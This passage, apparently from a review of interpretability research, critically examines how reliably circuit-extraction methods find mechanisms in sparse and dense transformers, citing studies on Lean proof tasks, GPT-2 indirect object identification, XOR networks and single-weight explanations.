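Replacing masks with another method might not solve the problem either. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, but some of them use cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce a model's MLP outputs from simpler features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests these transcoders in a toy model whose logical steps are known. They can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step connections that gives the same behaviour. If *A* activates *B* and *B* activates *C*, the graph could show *A* activating *C* directly and leave out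 *B*.

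## Repeating the extraction and testing weights without a task

Drori ran pruning 100 times, changing only the random seed, and some runs returned circuits with opposite rules. Studies also differ in which nodes they allow in a circuit and how they compare circuits. If a circuit changes with these choices, part of it comes from the method rather than the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by examining what single weights do on ordinary text, without extracting a circuit.

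### Circuits for short proofs

Sheng and Fu chose a task whose structure they knew in advance. Their models read some known statements and a goal, then predict the next tactic in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A tactic is a command that advances a proof. An atomic task needs one rule, such as joining a proof of *p* to a proof of *q* to prove "*p* and *q*". A compositional task combines rules. For example, to prove "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" without a proof of *r*, the model has to choose the left side of the "or" and build the "and" inside it. There are four atomic tasks and five compositional ones, and the names and irrelevant extra statements vary between prompts.

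They trained 8-layer transformers with about 416 million weights at five levels of sparsity (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of weights at zero), using three random seeds per level. After supervised training, they trained the models with reinforcement learning on compositional prompts. Even the sparsest of these models has 10% of its weights nonzero, so all of them are much denser than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

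They extracted from each model the three kinds of circuit described earlier. The core circuit is the most compact. The other two have a wider choice of nodes, and of these the fixed-loss pruning graph is closer to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because it keeps the fewest top-ranked nodes that meet a target loss.

None of these circuits is small. The core circuits kept 51% to 78% of their candidate nodes on average, depending on how the model was trained, and the fixed-loss graphs averaged about 42,000 nodes at a target loss of 0.12. The study therefore provides evidence about how extraction behaves, but little about circuits that a person could read.

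### Overlap between a dense and a sparse model

Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with a 75%-sparse one by taking the ten highest-scoring items from each and dividing the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. This Jaccard index is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For connections, each item is a group of connections that join the same kinds of node in the same layer and have the same relation to the atomic circuits. They did this separately for prompts that both models solved and for near misses.

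| Items compared | Solved prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.142 |
| Random groups, weighted by score | 0.155 | 0.137 |
| Attention heads, ties broken by head number | 0.666 | 0.554 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.027 |

At 75% sparsity, the connection groups overlap barely more than random ones would. On solved prompts at the other sparsity levels, the overlap with the dense model was clearly above its random baseline (for example, 0.326 against 0.186 at 50% sparsity). Each value comes from a single pair of models, so it's hard to tell whether 75% is special.

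The head overlap depends almost entirely on how ties are broken. A head's score is the number of selected connections that pass through it, and many heads have the same score. Suppose each list has ten places, the top two heads are 900 and 901 in the dense model and 950 and 951 in the sparse one, and heads 1 to 100 tie for third place in both. If ties go to the lowest number, heads 1 to 8 fill the remaining places on both lists, which then share 8 of 12 distinct heads, an overlap of 0.67. With the same models and scores, choosing the eight tied heads independently at random for each list gives an average of 0.64 shared heads and an overlap of about 0.03.

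These hypothetical values are close to the measured ones, so the high overlap seems to come mostly from using the same numbering in both models. Sheng and Fu also ranked heads by how much the loss changed when they deleted each one. Under this ranking, the overlap between the dense and sparse models was 0.006, about what two random lists of ten would have.

However, low head overlap is weak evidence that two models work differently. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change a transformer's output, so separately trained models could use the same mechanism in heads with different index numbers. Sheng and Fu examined one proof closely and found that both models followed roughly the same path, but with different components. Early reads fed a small selector in the middle layers, and a late attention write followed. Comparing what the heads attend to and copy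 would be more informative than comparing their index numbers.

### Extracting twice from the same model

Repeating the extraction on one model avoids the numbering problem. Sheng and Fu did this with two random seeds, and the top ten connection groups overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. In the 75%-sparse model, random choices from the same candidates would overlap almost as much, by 0.75 to 0.77, presumably because there are few groups to choose from.

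The order of the whole list is better evidence. On a measure that gives most weight to agreement near the top, the repeated rankings scored 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled ones. So the method mostly finds the same broad groups each time, but it may not find the same nodes, since a group can contain many individual connections.

Circuit sizes were also fairly stable. Repeating the extraction or merging queries with keys typically changed the share of nodes that a circuit kept by no more than 0.024. Neither altered the size rankings described earlier, which compare models whose reinforcement learning started from supervised training on all the tasks, on atomic tasks only, or on compositional tasks only.

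The ranking of models by circuit size changed with the target loss. In the fixed-loss graphs, the models trained on all tasks had the largest circuits at a target of 0.04, but the atomic-only models had the largest at 0.08 and above. Failed searches may explain some of this reversal, since only 30% of searches met the target of 0.04, compared with 71% at 0.12. A claim that one model has smaller circuits than another should therefore hold over a range of target losses, as Gao and colleagues' 16-fold ratio does. Such a claim is still only about size, because two circuits of equal size may have no nodes in common.

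### Deleting the nodes that only compositional proofs use

Some nodes in a compositional circuit don't appear in the circuits for its atomic parts. Sheng and Fu call these bridge nodes:

bridge nodes = nodes in the compositional circuit − nodes in any of its atomic circuits

If the bridge nodes combine rules, deleting them should harm compositional proofs and spare atomic ones. Sheng and Fu tested this by fixing the bridge nodes of the core circuits at their average values. They also deleted smaller sets of bridge nodes and, for comparison, equally large sets of other nodes matched by layer, type and how strongly the search had favoured them. The accuracies below are for a 75%-sparse model after reinforcement learning, and ranges cover three random choices of nodes.

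| Goal | Nothing deleted | All bridge nodes deleted | Some bridge nodes deleted | As many other nodes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*p* and *q*) or *r* | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.965–0.970 | 0.010–0.085 |
| (*p* or *q*) and *r* | 0.995 | 0.940 | 0.940–0.945 | 0.000–0.010 |
| (*p* and *q*) or (*r* and *s*) | 0.990 | 0.460 | 0.790–0.855 | 0.000 |
| (*p* and *q*) and *r* | 0.995 | 0.405 | 0.805–0.860 | 0.000 |
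| (*p* or *q*) or *r* | 0.975 | 0.295 | 0.840–0.920 | 0.000 |

Deleting the bridge nodes left accuracy on the atomic tasks at 0.995 or above, while deleting the other nodes reduced it to between 0 and 0.41. So the bridge nodes are specific to compositional proofs. The other nodes matter much more, but they matter for every task. Gao and colleagues' necessity test lacks this kind of cross-task check.

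The result is much less consistent in other models. Sheng and Fu ran the full deletion on four models and five tasks, and compositional accuracy fell by 0.01 or less in 9 of the 20 cases. The deleted sets in these cases contained up to 54,000 nodes, so the extraction had evidently included many nodes that the full model did not need.

They also report that models with the largest share of bridge nodes improved most on compositional proofs during reinforcement learning. But this pattern is based on only two groups of models, and the group with the larger gain (31 percentage points versus 25) had the smaller share (16% versus 34%). The result justifies further investigation but supports little beyond that.

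### Many circuits for one behaviour

Extraction can also give different results because more than one circuit reproduces the behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

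They then tried to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. XOR can be computed as "*x* or *y*, but not both" or as "*x* without *y*, or *y* without *x*", and a neuron's activations may fit either account. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each. Some of the circuits presumably differ only by a neuron that does no harm, so 85 overstates the number of distinct mechanisms. But the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of readings, which suggests that spare capacity is one source of the alternatives.

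Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2 on indirect object identification. They learned a mask over the edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, with deleted edges set to zero. They then learned a second mask with an added penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both chose the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

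When Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, compared with 20 edges without the penalty. They conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, and that no component is essential.

Their own measurements suggest a more modest conclusion. Deleting the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges and most of the rest of the model in place, but accuracy falls to 46%. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, the model should still have done the task. Either the 96 edges the two circuits share are crucial, or the second circuit works only when nearly everything else is deleted.

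The shared edges are probably crucial, since intersecting the circuits until only 11 edges remained produced a circuit that still scored over 90% on its own. Three of those edges, running from the input through the first MLP block and one head in layer 10 to the output, scored 86.7%. The circuits therefore seem to consist of a small common core and hundreds of edges that differ from run to run.

Chen and colleagues object that even the core is dispensable. Deleting any one of its three edges from the full model lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, though deleting any two lowers it to about 31%. When they banned all three, the search found no good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good ones for each of the two sentence templates separately. So whether the core is essential depends on whether the templates count as one task or two.

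### What "the circuit" can mean

Given these results, it is misleading to call the output of one search "the circuit for the task". "A circuit" is more accurate, and the description should include the replacement value, the target loss and the kinds of node allowed.

A task can have several sufficient circuits even if the model computes the answer in only one way, because the test can be too weak to tell the circuits apart. In the three-node network with two quoted strings, two circuits get every task prompt right, but only one of them agrees with the full model on other prompts.

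Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the model. This works only if the explanations make the same predictions. Drori's two pronoun rules predict opposite answers when both names have the same gender, so even someone who cares only about prediction has to choose between them. Preferring the smallest circuit is a poor way to choose, since having one fewer node is hardly a reason to believe one mechanism over another.

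A stricter search objective leaves fewer alternative circuits. Using Edge Pruning on indirect object identification, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar circuits overlapped by 0.06 when the search minimised task loss, and by 0.34 when it had to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The circuits found with the stricter objective had about 500 edges instead of 320. Gao and colleagues' search minimises task loss, the objective that gave the lower overlap. Circuits that imply different mechanisms can't all be faithful, although agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, because a search can make the same mistake every time.

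Researchers could also measure this variation routinely. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that should come with a measure of uncertainty (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025). They resampled the original prompts to make 100 new sets, repeated the extraction on each and measured how much the circuits overlapped. In GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, small changes to the data or settings gave very different circuits. They used attribution methods, so learned masks may vary by a different amount. For weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues could start by comparing the best few of the 256 pruning jobs they already run per circuit, which would need little extra computing.

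### When does a single weight matter?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test individual weights without choosing a task or a circuit. They set one nonzero weight in an MLP block to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. They then give the most affected places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions intended to identify when the weight matters. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best function checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`.

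Scoring a function takes four measurements of the average loss. *L*₀ is the loss of the intact model, and *L*₁ is the loss with the weight at zero everywhere. *L*ᵢₙ is the loss with the weight restored only where the function is true, and *L*ₒᵤₜ is the loss with it restored only where the function is false. Then

recovery = 1 − (*L*ᵢₙ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

inverse = 1 − (*L*ₒᵤₜ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

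score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it where the function is true brings the loss down to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else gives 2.3408, so inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75.

A function that is always true would have a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, which is a perfect score even though the function explains nothing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any function that is true at more than half of all positions. A function that picks positions at random has a score roughly equal to the share of positions it picks, so under this limit it could score up to about 0.5.

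The best function from 100 attempts might still fit chance patterns in the text it came from. To check this, they divide the text into 12 slices, choose the function using one slice and test it on others. The strictest measure, the robust rate, counts a weight only if its function's average score over ten unseen slices is at least 0.75 and reliably above what an uninformative function would get.

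| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on one unseen slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these measures.

The two Drori models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training data, and the sparse one has more than six times the robust rate of the other. The other two models differ in much more than sparsity, because one was trained on Python and the other (a public model with 70 million parameters) on general text. It is also unclear whether the two Drori models have the same pretraining loss, and a less capable model might be easier to describe because it does simpler things.

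Weights in dense models also tend to have smaller effects, which makes their scores noisier. This noise can't explain the whole gap, because the sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size. The percentages depend heavily on which language model writes the functions. Changing that model moved them by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

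This is good evidence for sparse training, and it avoids the main weakness of the pruning results. Only one weight changes at a time and the rest of the model keeps running, so the search can't produce a shortcut by deleting thousands of nodes.

For the same reason, it can't show that any pruned circuit is right. We can know when each weight matters without knowing how the weights combine, or even what a weight computes when it is active. Drori's pronoun circuit could consist entirely of weights with clear descriptions and still omit the attention pattern that the full model needs.

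### The weights without an explanation

Even in the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the sampled nonzero weights have no robust explanation. Weak effects can't be the main reason, because only about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects have a robust explanation. Some of the unexplained weights do barely affect the loss, so there is little to explain and their scores are mostly noise.

Others may have a simple role that the functions can't express. Most of the functions check only one token, and none keeps track of anything across a whole prompt. One weight in the string-closing circuit helps prevent the model from closing a string too early. When the function could use only the current token, the best score was −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When it could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the score rose to 0.83. A weight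 that depends on something 50 tokens earlier would fail this test even if its role were simple.

The remaining possibility is that many of these weights serve several unrelated purposes, as expected under superposition. A low score could also result from a limited set of functions or a weak language model, so the robust rate is best read as a lower bound on how many weights have a short description. A good next test would be to try functions that can track open brackets or strings. If they explained many more weights in the sparse models but few in the dense ones, weights with several unrelated purposes would look like a smaller problem for sparse models.

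Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count zero weights as interpretable, so they can say that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters have explanations. This is true but mostly reflects how sparse the models are. If a model has a million nonzero weights and a robust rate of 15%, 850,000 of those weights remain unexplained, however many others are zero.
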